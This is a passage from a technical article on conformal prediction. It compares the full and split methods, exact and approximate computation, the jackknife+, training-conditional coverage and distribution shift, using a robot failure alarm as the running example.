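- The full version adapted the model to the labelled images together with the test image, once for each candidate label.

Adaptation raised the models' accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The full version kept average coverage at the target level, and its prediction sets were nearly 27% smaller than the split version's. The naive version also produced smaller sets than the split version, but its coverage fell below the target. On some data sets even the split version missed the target, which the researchers attribute partly to the labelled and test images having different patients and a different mix of diagnoses.

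The experiment did not include a model adapted to some of the labelled images and calibrated on the rest. The 27% therefore measures the benefit of adapting the score to the examples, not the benefit of the full method over a hold-out set.

The adaptation method may explain why false labels did little harm. It represents each category as the sum of the vectors for its text description and its labelled images. With 16 labelled images per category, a test image contributes one of 18 vectors to the category under test, so it cannot change the model much. Refitting a flexible neural network does not limit a single example's influence in this way.

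Studies of other models give mixed results. In simulations in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, the full method gave substantially narrower intervals in every setting, especially in small samples. A 2018 comparison described in *Design-based conformal prediction* found that the two methods often gave very similar intervals, and recommended the split method because it is faster. *Comparing Performance of Different Inductive and Transductive Conformal Predictors* (Carlsson, Bendtsen and Ahlberg, 2017) compared methods for limited data, using spam and drug discovery data, and found that the full method had the best validity, which concerns coverage, not set size.

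A false label on a new state does not affect the nearest-neighbour alarm, because no state counts as its own neighbour and a new state does not change the threshold. Leave-one-out scores can give other models part of this protection. The model that scores a new state is then fitted without it, but the state can still affect the scores of the old points.

The class-balanced random forest, which did about as well as the nearest-neighbour alarm in the obstacle task, has no such built-in protection. Linusson and colleagues also found that models in its family work better in the split form. If Feldman and colleagues had been able to run the forest in the full form with all 25 failures, it could have guaranteed lower miss rates but might also have given more false alarms.

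## Computing full conformal prediction for other models

The nearest-neighbour alarm needs no refitting, because its threshold can stay fixed while the robot runs. To use most other models with full conformal prediction, a developer must refit the model for every state the robot reaches, find a shortcut, or accept a weaker guarantee.

### The cost of refitting

Full conformal prediction with whole-set scores fits the model once for each candidate value of each new case. With leave-one-out scores, it needs N + 1 fits per candidate because each score comes from a model that omits a different point. However, Abad, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) report in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction at Scale via Influence Functions* that leave-one-out scores generally give smaller prediction sets.

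An alarm tests only one label, "unsafe", so with 25 failures it needs either one fit or 26 for each new state. If the robot checks its state 20 times a second, it has 50 milliseconds per check, or just under 2 milliseconds for each of 26 fits. That may be enough for a small linear model. With a neural network that takes ten minutes to train, 26 fits would take over four hours for each check.

Computing time also rises steeply with the amount of data, since there are more fits and each takes longer. Abad and colleagues ran the leave-one-out form of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 1,000 artificial data points. Processing 100 test points took about five days, or more than an hour each.

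### Exact shortcuts

For some models, we can calculate the result of refitting without actually refitting. In the earlier example with the numbers 2, 4, 5 and 9, every score was the absolute value of a linear function of the candidate y, because the mean is linear in y.

The same holds for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Its predictions are weighted sums of the observed values, and the weights depend only on the inputs. The score of old point i is therefore |aᵢ + bᵢy|, and we can compute aᵢ and bᵢ once. Two such functions normally cross at most twice, so the candidate's rank can change at no more than 2N values of y. We find these values, sort them and check the rank between them. In the four-number example they are −1.67, 2, 4, 5, 6.67, 9 and 10, and the prediction set runs from the first to the last. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors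 via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) dates the exact method for ridge regression to 2001.

The lasso is harder because its penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. As y changes, coefficients become zero or stop being zero, and the residuals are linear in y only between these changes. *Fast Exact Conformalization of Lasso using Piecewise Linear Homotopy* (Lei, 2017) gives an algorithm that tracks the residuals across these changes with only one lasso fit. It starts at the value the model predicts for the new case, because adding a perfectly predicted point leaves the fit unchanged. It then moves y up and down, calculates where the next coefficient will become zero or nonzero, and solves for the crossings in between.

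Lei tested the method on simulated data with 200 points and 500 input variables, of which five mattered. The coverage target was 90%.

| Method | Coverage | Average interval length | Seconds per data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, on a grid of candidates | 93.7% | 4.15 | 93.9 |
| Full, exact | 89.5% | 3.61 | 7.8 |
| Split | 89.9% | 4.09 | 0.01 |

The exact intervals were 12% shorter than the split ones. The grid version covered too much because of how it filled the gaps between grid values. *Conformalization of Sparse Generalized Linear Models* (2023) extends this kind of path-following to other loss functions, including ones less sensitive to outliers.

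Cherubin and colleagues use a different property. In the leave-one-out form, each model differs from the one fitted to the N old points in only two ways: it includes the new point and omits one old point. If a model can learn one point and unlearn another cheaply, it never needs a full refit. They worked this out for three kinds of model:

- For a score that adds up the distances to several nearest neighbours, the program stores those distances for every old point. A new point replaces the largest of them if it is closer.
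- For a kernel density estimate, the program stores each old point's sum of bumps and adds the new point's bump.
- For a least-squares support vector machine, a known formula updates the coefficients directly.

With 100,000 data points, a nearest-neighbour prediction took 0.63 seconds instead of about two hours. Making 20,000 such predictions would take an estimated 5.5 hours, including preparation, instead of 9.3 years.

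Random forests gain much less. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data, and about 37% of the samples leave out any given point. The developer can train the trees that omit the new point in advance, but the other 63% can only be trained once it arrives. With about 46,000 data points, one prediction still took 43 hours, down from 82. Cherubin and colleagues expect models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks, to be particularly difficult. The effect of each training example depends on the examples before it, so unlearning one means correcting for all the later ones.

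### Why approximations can lose the guarantee

When no exact shortcut exists, a common solution is to fit the model to the old points and then add the new one using less computation than a full refit. This breaks the symmetry that the proof of coverage requires, because the model is fully fitted to the old points but not to the new one.

With a grid of candidate values, this problem can reduce coverage to zero. Suppose the grid consists of whole numbers, and we test 7.3 by fitting the model with 7 in its place. A very flexible model reproduces every value in its data, so all the old scores are zero. It predicts 7 for the new point, whose score is 0.3, and we reject 7.3. We would reject every other value between grid points too, and a true value from a continuous distribution falls between grid points with probability one.

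Rounding the old values in the same way restores the symmetry, provided the grid does not depend on the data. Bian and Barber note that guarantees exist for discretised versions of the full method. If the grid instead spans the range of the old values, coverage falls by at most 2/(N + 1), according to a result that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite. With N = 25, that is 7.7 percentage points. An alarm avoids the problem because it tests only one label.

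A one-step update is more useful for an alarm. The developer trains the model once, then adjusts it slightly towards each new point. Abad and colleagues use influence functions, which estimate from the slope and curvature of the training loss how much one example affects the fit. For each old point they approximate the leave-one-out score as

current loss + estimated effect of adding the new point − estimated effect of including the old one.

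This reduced the five-day computation to under an hour. In simulations with 600 training points, the approximate p-values were within 0.001 of the exact ones. In theory, the error in the scores shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but this result assumes a smooth loss with a single best fit, which neural networks generally lack. It also gives no coverage guarantee for a finite data set. The estimate could be poor for an alarm trained on 25 failures, even with several hundred safe states, because removing one of so few failures could change the fit considerably, and the estimate is least reliable for large changes.

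Bayesian models allow another approximation. We can represent a Bayesian model by a collection of samples, each a plausible fit to the data, and add a candidate by reweighting the samples, as in the earlier example with two fits. This would be exact with unlimited samples, but if we have only 100, all drawn to fit the old data, few or none may fit an unusual new point, so the new point influences the model less than it should.

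Some approximations have guarantees under further conditions. *Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) gives coverage bounds for certain kernel methods, which predict from similarities between data points. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) gives an approximation that avoids recomputing the threshold for every candidate. The approximation's coverage matches the full method's in large samples if removing one data point hardly changes the scores.

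### Cross-conformal prediction and the jackknife+

Cross-validation offers a way to use all the data without refitting for each new case. In leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction, a version of Vovk's method, an alarm with 25 failures would work as follows:

1. Before the robot runs, fit 25 models, each to all the data except one failure.
2. Score each new state with all 25 models, and compare each score with the same model's score for the failure it omitted.
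3. Count a win for the new state whenever its score is higher, meaning that it looks less like the other failures than the omitted failure does.
4. Give no alert if the new state has at least k wins, with k calculated as before. Otherwise, give an alert.

Each check requires 25 model evaluations but no fitting. No model is fitted to the new state, so a false "unsafe" label on that state cannot pull the model towards it.

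The jackknife+ of Barber and colleagues applies the same idea to intervals. The model that omits old point i makes a prediction pᵢ for the new case and has an error of rᵢ on the omitted point. The lower limit is the ⌊ε(N + 1)⌋-th smallest value of pᵢ − rᵢ, and the upper limit is the k-th smallest value of pᵢ + rᵢ. For the four numbers with ε = 20%, these are simply the lowest and highest values in the last two columns:

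| Number left out | Mean of the other three (pᵢ) | Error (rᵢ) | pᵢ − rᵢ | pᵢ + rᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 3.67 | 5.33 | −1.67 | 9 |

The interval from −1.67 to 10 is the same as the full conformal one. When the score is distance from the mean, the cross-conformal and full methods always agree, because computing the mean without two of the points does not change which of the two is farther from it.

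The same model predicts both the omitted point and the new point, unlike in the ordinary leave-one-out approach. This fixes the problem in the earlier example, where the ordinary approach had zero coverage. Each model that omits one of the four points predicts 3 with an error of 3, so the interval runs from 0 to 6 and contains the true value, 0.

### Where the factor of two comes from

Barber and colleagues prove that the jackknife+ and leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction have coverage of at least 1 − 2ε for any exchangeable data and any symmetric model. They also construct cases in which the coverage of the jackknife+ falls to about 1 − 2ε as N grows, so no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions.

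The proof treats the comparisons as games in a tournament among all N + 1 points, including the new one. The model for each game is fitted without either point, so the result does not depend on which of them is new. Every point is equally likely to be the new one, so the probability that the new point wins k or more games equals the expected share of points that win k or more.

In the full method, all the scores for a candidate rank the points in a single order, so only the top N + 1 − k players can have at least k wins. In the tournament, each game uses a different model, so A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. If these three also beat everyone else, they share first place with N − 1 wins each, while a single ranking would allow only two players to have that many.

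To find the worst case for 25 recorded failures and one new one, suppose m of the 26 players have at least k wins each. On average they win half of the games they play against each other, so at least one of them wins no more than (m − 1)/2 of those. It can also beat the 26 − m players outside the group. Its total must be at least k, so

k ≤ 26 − m + (m − 1)/2, which gives m ≤ 51 − 2k.

Dividing m by 26 gives the highest possible miss rate:

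| Target (ε) | Wins needed for silence (k) | Highest miss rate, full method | Highest miss rate, cross-conformal | General limit (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 24 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 15% | 23 | 11.5% | 19.2% | 30% |
| 20% | 21 | 19.2% | 34.6% | 40% |

At ε = 5%, the miss rate stays within its target, because the alarm misses a failure only if the new state wins all 25 games, and only one player in a tournament can do that. At ε = 10%, three players can have 24 wins each, so the miss rate could exceed its target. A developer who must guarantee a miss rate of at most 10% would have to require all 25 wins, which limits the miss rate to 3.8% but causes more false alarms.

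Leaving out the failures one group at a time instead of one by one saves computation but weakens the guarantee further. With 25 failures in five groups, the developer fits five models instead of 25, but the general limit on the miss rate rises from 2ε to 2ε plus 13 percentage points.

Random forests need only one round of training, because we can imitate a model trained without a given failure by ignoring every tree that was trained on it. The class-balanced forest in the obstacle task could have used all 25 failures this way. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* proves the 1 − 2ε guarantee for such ensembles, provided the number of trees is drawn at random.

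#### Removing the factor of two

Barber and colleagues also describe a more cautious interval, the jackknife-minmax, which has coverage of at least 1 − ε. It starts from the lowest and highest of the N predictions for the new case and extends both outward by the k-th smallest leave-one-out error. They find it generally too wide.

The equivalent alarm would take the lowest of the new state's 25 scores and sound if it is no higher than the k-th smallest score of the omitted failures. The miss rate is then at most ε. To see why, consider the group of failures among the 26 that the alarm would miss if they were the new one, and pick the one whose lowest score is smallest. The alarm misses this failure only if its lowest score is higher than the scores of at least k other failures. Those k must be outside the group, because every score of a failure in the group is at least as high as the picked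 failure's lowest score. The group therefore contains at most 26 − k failures, as in the full method.

This alarm sounds more often because a single model with a low score is enough to trigger it. With nearest-neighbour distances, however, the lowest of the 25 scores is the distance to the nearest recorded failure, so the alarm is identical to the one whose threshold Feldman and colleagues compute in advance.

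### The tournament correction

Leaving both players out of the model is only one way to treat them alike. In *Approximating full conformal prediction*, Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that any of the approximations above can be used, provided both players enter the model by the same route. For the game between the new point and old point i, they:

1. fit the model to the old points other than i;
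2. add point i and the new point by the same approximation;
3. score both points and give the win to the one with the higher score.

These methods compare the new point with each training point and keep the candidate if the new point wins fewer than (1 − ε)(N + 1) comparisons. The grid method rounds the values of both points in each comparison. The one-step update adjusts the model towards both points at once, and the Bayesian method reweights its samples for both. Leaving both points out gives leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction.

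The tournament argument applies unchanged, so coverage is at least 1 − 2ε however poor the approximation is. The table for 25 failures also applies. The correction takes about N times as much computation as the approximation alone, but much of the extra work can happen in advance. A corrected one-step alarm would need 25 fits before the robot runs and 25 small updates for each new state, instead of 26 fits per state.

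Coverage is closer to 1 − ε when the scores are stable. Suppose that moving one old point from the exact fit to the approximate update changes the new point's score by more than δ with probability at most ν. If a win requires a lead of more than 2δ, coverage is at least

1 − ε − 3√ν.

The square root makes this condition demanding. A probability of 0.01% lowers the coverage guarantee by 3 percentage points, and a probability of 1% lowers it by 30.

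An uncorrected approximation has a similar bound, but only if the approximation barely changes the new point's score. This condition is much harder to meet, because a flexible model may fit a point almost perfectly when trained on it but predict it badly when it is left out. In simulations with 100 data points and 20 input variables, the condition for the corrected methods held with much smaller δ and ν than the condition for the uncorrected approximation.

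#### The experiments

Bhattacharyya and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected methods on simulated data with 100 points, a 90% coverage target and between 20 and 100 input variables. They tested a grid of ten values, a one-step update and 100 Bayesian samples, as well as the residuals of a model fitted only to the old points. With few variables, correction made little difference. As the number of variables approached the number of data points, every uncorrected method's coverage fell far below 90%, while the corrected methods stayed close to 90%.

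They also repeated two published experiments on diabetes progression in 442 patients, each described by ten variables. With a grid of 100 values and a 90% target, the correction raised coverage from 88.8% to 90.1% and lengthened the average interval by 2%. With Bayesian samples and an 80% target, the corrected and uncorrected versions both covered 79.9% of new patients, with intervals of the same average length. The uncorrected approximations were already accurate because there were many more patients than variables, so no single patient could affect the fit much.

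## What an average guarantee says about one detector

The guarantees so far limit the miss rate averaged over both the recorded failures and the new one. But a team records one set of failures and builds one alarm from it, and that alarm's miss rate may be well above ε for as long as the team uses it. For example, a 10% average allows one set of failures in ten to produce an alarm that misses every failure, provided the other nine produce alarms that miss none.

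A training-conditional guarantee limits the miss rate of a single alarm built from a particular set of failures. That set may be unrepresentative, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. For example, 95% of possible sets might produce an alarm that misses at most 10% of future failures. These guarantees need slightly more than exchangeability, so we now assume that failures are independent draws from one distribution.

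### How much split-calibrated alarms vary

If the score is fixed before calibration and has no ties, we can work out exactly how the miss rate varies. Consider the score that a share e of all possible failures exceed. The alarm's miss rate is above e exactly when its threshold lies below that score. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the N recorded scores, so this happens when at most N − k of them exceed that score. Each does so independently with probability e, which gives

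Pr(miss rate > e) = Σ C(N, j) eʲ (1 − e)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to N − k.

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j failures out of N. Equivalently, coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and N + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(N + 1), which matches the rank argument, and the result again does not depend on the distribution of the scores.

With ten failures and a 10% target, k is 10 and only the term (1 − e)¹⁰ remains, so the probability of a miss rate above 15% is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The table lists other cases with the same target.

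| Recorded failures (N) | Average miss rate | Chance that the alarm misses over 10% | Chance that it misses over 15% | Miss rate that 95% of alarms stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 35% | 20% | 25.9% |
| 25 | 7.7% | 27% | 9% | 17.6% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 43% | 11% | 17.4% |
| 99 | 10.0% | 46% | 6% | 15.3% |
| 200 | 10.0% | 47% | 1.5% | 13.6% |

Even with 200 failures, nearly half of all alarms miss more failures than the target allows, because the average miss rate is close to 10% and individual alarms fall on either side of it. More data reduces how far an alarm's miss rate can exceed the target, but going from 25 failures to 50 hardly helps, because rounding makes the alarm with 25 more cautious.

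Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues observed this spread in practice in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of colon tissue to recognise nine tissue types, then calibrated it many times with a coverage target of 90%, each time on a fresh set of between 10 and 200 images. They measured the coverage of each calibrated classifier separately. With calibration sets of ten, 19% of the classifiers had coverage below 85%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. With sets of 200, the shortfall disappeared.

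Average coverage was above 90% throughout, so the theory held. Kladny and colleagues object to how people use it, because the average describes a hospital that recalibrates with new data before each round of use, whereas a real hospital would calibrate once and apply the same classifier to many patients. They warn that because the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, it may encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on sets that are too small.

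### Why the full method can do worse

Bian and Barber proved that full conformal prediction has no comparable training-conditional guarantee without further assumptions. For any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, they construct a symmetric model for which the data set produces coverage of almost zero with probability close to ε.

A simplified version shows how this is possible. Suppose every failure has a random digit from 0 to 9, such as the last digit of one of its measurements. To score a failure, we add the digits of all the other failures. The score is 1 if the sum ends in 0, and otherwise it is 0. This score is symmetric, so the average guarantee holds. With 100 recorded failures and a target miss rate of 20%, k is 81, so the alarm is silent only if the new state scores 1 and at least 81 of the recorded failures score 0.

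The new state's score depends only on the 100 recorded digits, so every new state gets the same score. For nine data sets in ten, the sum of the recorded digits does not end in 0, so every new state scores 0 and the alarm always sounds. For the other one in ten, the sum ends in 0 and every new state scores 1. A recorded failure then scores 1 only if it has the same digit as the new state. About ten of the 100 do, and hardly ever more than 19, so the alarm is almost always silent. The average miss rate is about 10%, well within the target, but one team in ten gets an alarm that misses practically every failure.

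Bian and Barber use a clock with many positions instead of ten digits, and a regression model that makes absurd predictions when the hand stops in a certain part of the dial. At ε = 10%, their general formula gives a positive probability of disaster only above roughly 38,000 data points, although the digit example needs just 100.

The split method avoids this problem because the calibration scores are independent once the model is fixed. With enough of them, the threshold will be close to its ideal value. In the full method, every point affects the other points' scores, so the scores can all be misleading in the same way.

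Bian and Barber call their constructions extremely unrealistic, so they also tested an ordinary linear model with almost no penalty on large coefficients. They used 500 data points, a 90% coverage target and 200 simulated data sets for each setting. With 125, 250 or 1,000 input variables, the full method's error rate stayed near 10% in each data set. With 500 variables, it varied widely and was substantially above 10% in a large share of the data sets. The split method stayed near 10% in every setting.

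The trouble at 500 arises because the model has about as many coefficients as data points, so changing one point can greatly change its predictions. Leave-one-out regression intervals can also have poor coverage under this condition.

### What stability restores

Bian and Barber suggested that a training-conditional guarantee might still hold for stable models, whose predictions hardly change when the training data change slightly. Liang and Barber (2025), in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods*, proved that it does. In their proof, they imagine m additional data points. If m is large, the share that the prediction set misses is a good estimate of its true error rate. If the model is stable, adding all m points to the training data would hardly change its predictions. The original and additional points then have nearly interchangeable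 scores, so a ranking argument applies to all of them together.

The theorem covers full conformal sets that use a regression model's prediction errors as scores, after a slight increase in the threshold. Even for a perfectly stable model, the guaranteed error rate is ε plus

3 √(ln(1/δ) / 2N),

with confidence 1 − 3δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 1/60. With 25 data points, the extra term is 86 percentage points, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee. Reducing it to 10 points takes 1,843 data points.

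Developers also need to know that their model is stable. Liang and Barber cite a proof that no test on data can reliably certify stability without further assumptions. For some methods, such as ridge regression, stability can be proved from how the algorithm works, but most modern models are too complex for such a proof.

In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds for Uniformly Stable Learning Algorithms*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) obtained a faster rate under stronger assumptions. For ridge regression, their extra term halves when the amount of data quadruples, while they calculate that Liang and Barber's approach would need 32 times as much data for the same reduction. However, their term grows with the number of input variables, so the bound is again weaker for small data sets with many measurements.

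#### The nearest-neighbour alarm

Amann extended the stability result from prediction errors to scores in general. The main condition is that removing one reference point hardly changes a new point's score when the data set is large. We can use this result to study the nearest-neighbour alarm, which scores a state by its distance to the nearest recorded failure. Removing a failure changes a new state's score only if that failure was the nearest one. With N recorded failures, the probability of this is 1/N, so the score is stable whatever the distribution of failures.

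Amann's basic theorem applies to a threshold raised by a fixed amount. As failures accumulate, the distances between neighbours shrink towards zero, so any fixed amount would eventually make the alarm sound almost everywhere that failures occur. To avoid this, we can multiply all distances by N^(1/d), where d is the number of measurements that describe a state. This keeps typical distances at a constant size and does not change which states set off the alarm.

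If the failures have a bounded probability density on a bounded region, the rescaled distances meet the conditions of Amann's stronger theorem, which does not require raising the threshold. The miss rate of the individual alarm then approaches ε as N grows, so with enough data the alarm cannot fail as it does in the digit example.

This does not settle the matter for 25 failures. Amann also gives a bound for finite samples, but it is very loose. For 95% confidence that the alarm's miss rate exceeds its target by less than 10 percentage points, the bound requires more than 130,000 failures, even if we increase the radius by the average nearest-neighbour distance.

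The alarm could also be built from an unlucky sample. Suppose one failure in ten is of a kind that lies far from all the others. A set of 25 failures then has a 7% chance (0.9²⁵) of containing none of that kind. If so, the alarm may miss every such failure, as well as some of the others.

#### Full conformal coverage in engineering models

Experiments with well-behaved models are more encouraging than the proofs. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* measured how much the full method's coverage varied across 100 repetitions of each experiment with new data. The researchers fitted polynomial models to two standard test functions, one with three inputs and one describing water flow through a borehole. Each model had about 50 coefficients and was fitted to 200 data points.

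They then found that the split method would need 200 calibration points, with either function, for its coverage to vary by the same amount. The full method was therefore as consistent as if they had fitted the model to all 200 points and calibrated it on another 200.

If this held for 25 failures, a full conformal alarm would vary about as much as a fixed-score alarm calibrated on 25 failures, and the second row of the first table would describe it. But these polynomial models had four times as many data points as coefficients, which makes them stable. The study warns that the guaranteed coverage could fall significantly when a model has about as many coefficients as data points.

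### The price of a stronger promise

For a fixed score, the binomial formula also gives the number of failures needed for a high-confidence guarantee. If the threshold is the highest of N scores, the miss rate exceeds e with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so N must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − e), or roughly 3/e.

The full method's average guarantee also implies a high-confidence guarantee. If the average miss rate is at most ε, the probability that one alarm's miss rate exceeds e is at most ε/e, because otherwise those bad alarms alone would push the average above ε. This holds for any symmetric score, including the one in the digit example. But for 95% confidence, the developer has to set ε to a twentieth of e, which is a much stricter target than e itself.

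| Limit on the miss rate | Failures needed for an average guarantee | For 95% confidence, fixed score | The same, with one failure above the threshold | For 95% confidence, full method with any symmetric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 46 | 199 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 93 | 399 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 473 | 1,999 |

Using the second-highest score as the threshold, so that the most extreme failure no longer sets it, needs about half as many failures again.

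Luo and colleagues, who calibrated the driver and grasping alarms, prefer the average guarantee partly because they estimate that a high-confidence one needs on the order of 1/ε² examples. The table shows that this estimate is too pessimistic for a fixed score, where the number needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The 1/ε² estimate comes from a cruder bound, which Bian and Barber reproduce from earlier work by Vovk. With confidence 1 − δ, it limits the miss rate to ε + √(ln(1/δ)/2N). To get this bound down to 10%, 5% or 1% with 95% confidence, a developer would need more than about 150, 600 or 15,000 failures.

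The cruder bound is the same for rare and common misses, although a count of rare events varies much less. For a 1% miss rate, the exact formula reduces the number of examples required from about 15,000 to 299. An average guarantee still needs only about a third as many examples as a high-confidence one, so Luo and colleagues have a point, but the difference is a constant factor.

The argument for using every failure twice also depends on the choice of guarantee. The next table lists the lowest miss rates that a developer with 25 failures can guarantee without alerting constantly or at random.

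| Use of the 25 failures | Average guarantee | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, all 25 for calibration | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| 5 to fit the score, 20 for calibration | 4.8% | 13.9% |
| 15 to fit the score, 10 for calibration | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| All 25 for both, any symmetric score | 3.8% | 76.9% |

Using all 25 failures both to fit the score and to calibrate it gives as good an average guarantee as a fixed score would, but a far worse high-confidence guarantee than holding some out. The 76.9% figure allows for the worst symmetric score. The nearest-neighbour alarm probably does much better, but the stability results are too weak at this sample size to prove it. A developer who must vouch for one particular alarm therefore has a good reason to hold out some failures.

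### Testing the finished alarm

A developer can also build the alarm from all the recorded failures and then test it on new ones. This works however the alarm was built, because the test failures played no part in its design. If the alarm catches all of 29 new failures, its miss rate is below 10% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for a fixed score.

A good alarm can easily fail such a strict test. An alarm with a true miss rate of 5% catches 29 failures in a row only 23% of the time, and one with a 1% miss rate does so 75% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson method (1934) gives a valid upper limit on the miss rate after any number of misses. If the alarm misses three of 50 new failures, the upper limit is 14.8% at 95% confidence.

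Some researchers have instead used conformal prediction to certify that a robot or control system is safe. They score each test run 1 if it was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, then apply the training-conditional theorem for split calibration. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that this reasoning is wrong. One of the three papers they criticise is by Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, two of whom later worked on the nearest-neighbour alarm.

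Their counterexample uses two test runs and an ε of at least 2/3. The predicted set for the next run then contains both outcomes if both test runs were unsafe, and only "safe" otherwise. According to the theorem, with confidence at least E², the set covers the next run with probability at least 1 − E.

Suppose E is 30% and half of all runs are unsafe. A quarter of the time, both test runs are unsafe, and the set contains both outcomes, so it is always right. The rest of the time, the set contains only "safe", which is right half the time instead of the required 70%. The theorem holds, since 25% is more than E², or 9%, but only because of the uninformative sets that contain both outcomes. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem cannot be used to determine how often the system is unsafe, and recommend binomial methods such as Clopper–Pearson.

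Coppola and Mazo are right that a prediction of "safe" does not itself show that the unsafe rate is at most E. But the calculation can support a valid rule if we report "the unsafe rate is at most E" only when the prediction set contains only "safe". If the true rate is above E, we make a false report with probability at most 1 − E², so the rule has confidence E². Clopper–Pearson limits come from the same binomial sum, and after 59 runs without a failure, both approaches limit the unsafe rate to 5% with 95% confidence. Using the binomial method directly is still better, because it handles any number of failures. The conformal theorem also requires the user to choose ε and E before seeing the data, and Coppola and Mazo point out that in one of the papers they were chosen afterwards.

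#### Bounds that need no separate test

Scenario optimisation, a technique from control engineering, can give a high-confidence guarantee without a hold-out set if the alarm has few adjustable numbers. Suppose the alarm sounds when the state is inside the smallest ball that contains all N recorded failures. With d measurements per state, the ball has d + 1 adjustable numbers, d for its centre and one for its radius. At most d + 1 failures on its surface are enough to determine the ball, so the others act as a kind of test set. The probability that the alarm's miss rate exceeds e is at most the probability that d or fewer of N independent events occur, when each has probability e.

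With 25 failures and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the miss rate is 17.6% for one measurement. It rises to about 54% for the nine measurements that describe the simulated quadcopter's state, and is useless for 25 or more. A single ball around the failures may also contain many safe states. The nearest-neighbour alarm fits the failures more closely, but every recorded failure helps to shape its region, so none is left to test it.

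### When an average is enough

An average guarantee suits a product that each customer calibrates separately. Suppose 1,000 warehouses each record 25 failures of their own robots and calibrate an alarm with a fixed score and a 10% target. Some alarms will miss more than 15% of failures and others almost none, but the average across the warehouses will be close to 7.7%. A manufacturer that cares about the total number of missed failures can rely on that figure if the warehouses have similar numbers of failures, but a single warehouse can't, because its own alarm may miss more.

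If the manufacturer instead calibrates one alarm on 25 failures and installs it in all 1,000 warehouses, every copy has the same miss rate. There is a 27% chance that this rate is above 10%, and a 9% chance that it is above 15%. Adding warehouses does not average out an unlucky calibration, because all of them depend on the same 25 failures. The manufacturer needs a high-confidence guarantee, either from a larger calibration set or from a test on new failures. A large fleet should produce new failures sooner than a single robot would.

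A robot that keeps learning falls between these cases. Shafer and Vovk stress that if a full conformal predictor adds each new example to its data before making the next prediction, its long-run error rate also stays within ε, even though successive predictions share most of their data. An alarm updated after every failure would therefore not keep one unlucky threshold indefinitely. But the operator would have to record every failure, including those the alarm missed, and with only a few failures a year, the error rate could take decades to settle within ε.

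## When future failures differ from the recorded ones

All these guarantees assume that a new failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This may stop being true when a robot moves to another building, receives new software or starts to act on its own alarm.

The assumption concerns only the failures. Feldman and colleagues point out that the robot's starting positions or dynamics can change without affecting the limit on misses, as long as the error states keep the same distribution. For example, a quadcopter that starts farther from the obstacles may still hit them in the same places and at the same speeds. The limit also holds if safe runs change or failures become more or less common, although unfamiliar safe situations may cause more false alarms.

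Future failures also don't have to be independent of one another. Luo and colleagues require only that each new unsafe situation be exchangeable with the recorded ones. Situations from the same drive can be closely related, so misses may come in clusters even though the limit applies to each situation. This matters little to a single driver, who will rarely have more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have several misses at once. In the two collections of driving scenes that Luo and colleagues used, misses were not highly correlated.

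### How much a shift can cost

The total variation distance, d, between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a tenth of future failures are of an entirely new kind and the rest follow the old distribution, d is 0.1.

When new failures are at distance d from the recorded ones, Feldman and colleagues limit the miss rate to

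ε + (N/(N + 1)) (2d − d²).

The theorem as printed has its inequality reversed, so it states an upper limit on coverage, but the proof gives a lower limit. With ε = 5%, 25 failures and d = 0.1, the miss rate could be as high as 0.05 + (25/26)(0.2 − 0.01), or about 23%.

The formula comes from Barber and colleagues, who compare the data with a version in which the new point has swapped places with a recorded one. We can pair draws from the two distributions so that they agree with probability 1 − d. A swap affects two points, and both pairs agree with probability (1 − d)², so the swap changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − (1 − d)² = 2d − d². The factor N/(N + 1) appears because one of the N + 1 possible swaps leaves the new point in place.

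For this problem, a shorter argument gives a lower limit than the first one whenever d is below 1 − 1/N. Once the developer has built the alarm, it misses a new failure exactly when that failure lies outside the region. Changing the distribution of the new failure changes the probability of this event by at most d, so the miss rate is at most ε + d, or 15% in the example. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves this limit for the split method. The swapping argument is more useful when the recorded failures come from different distributions, for example because conditions drifted during collection.

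Total variation distance can be large even when a shift barely affects coverage. Suppose an alarm uses a fixed scoring function, and a software update makes the scores come out in odd hundredths instead of even ones. No new score equals an old one, so the distance between the two score distributions is 1, the maximum, yet hardly any scores have crossed the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is often much smaller because it compares only the probabilities of falling below each possible threshold.

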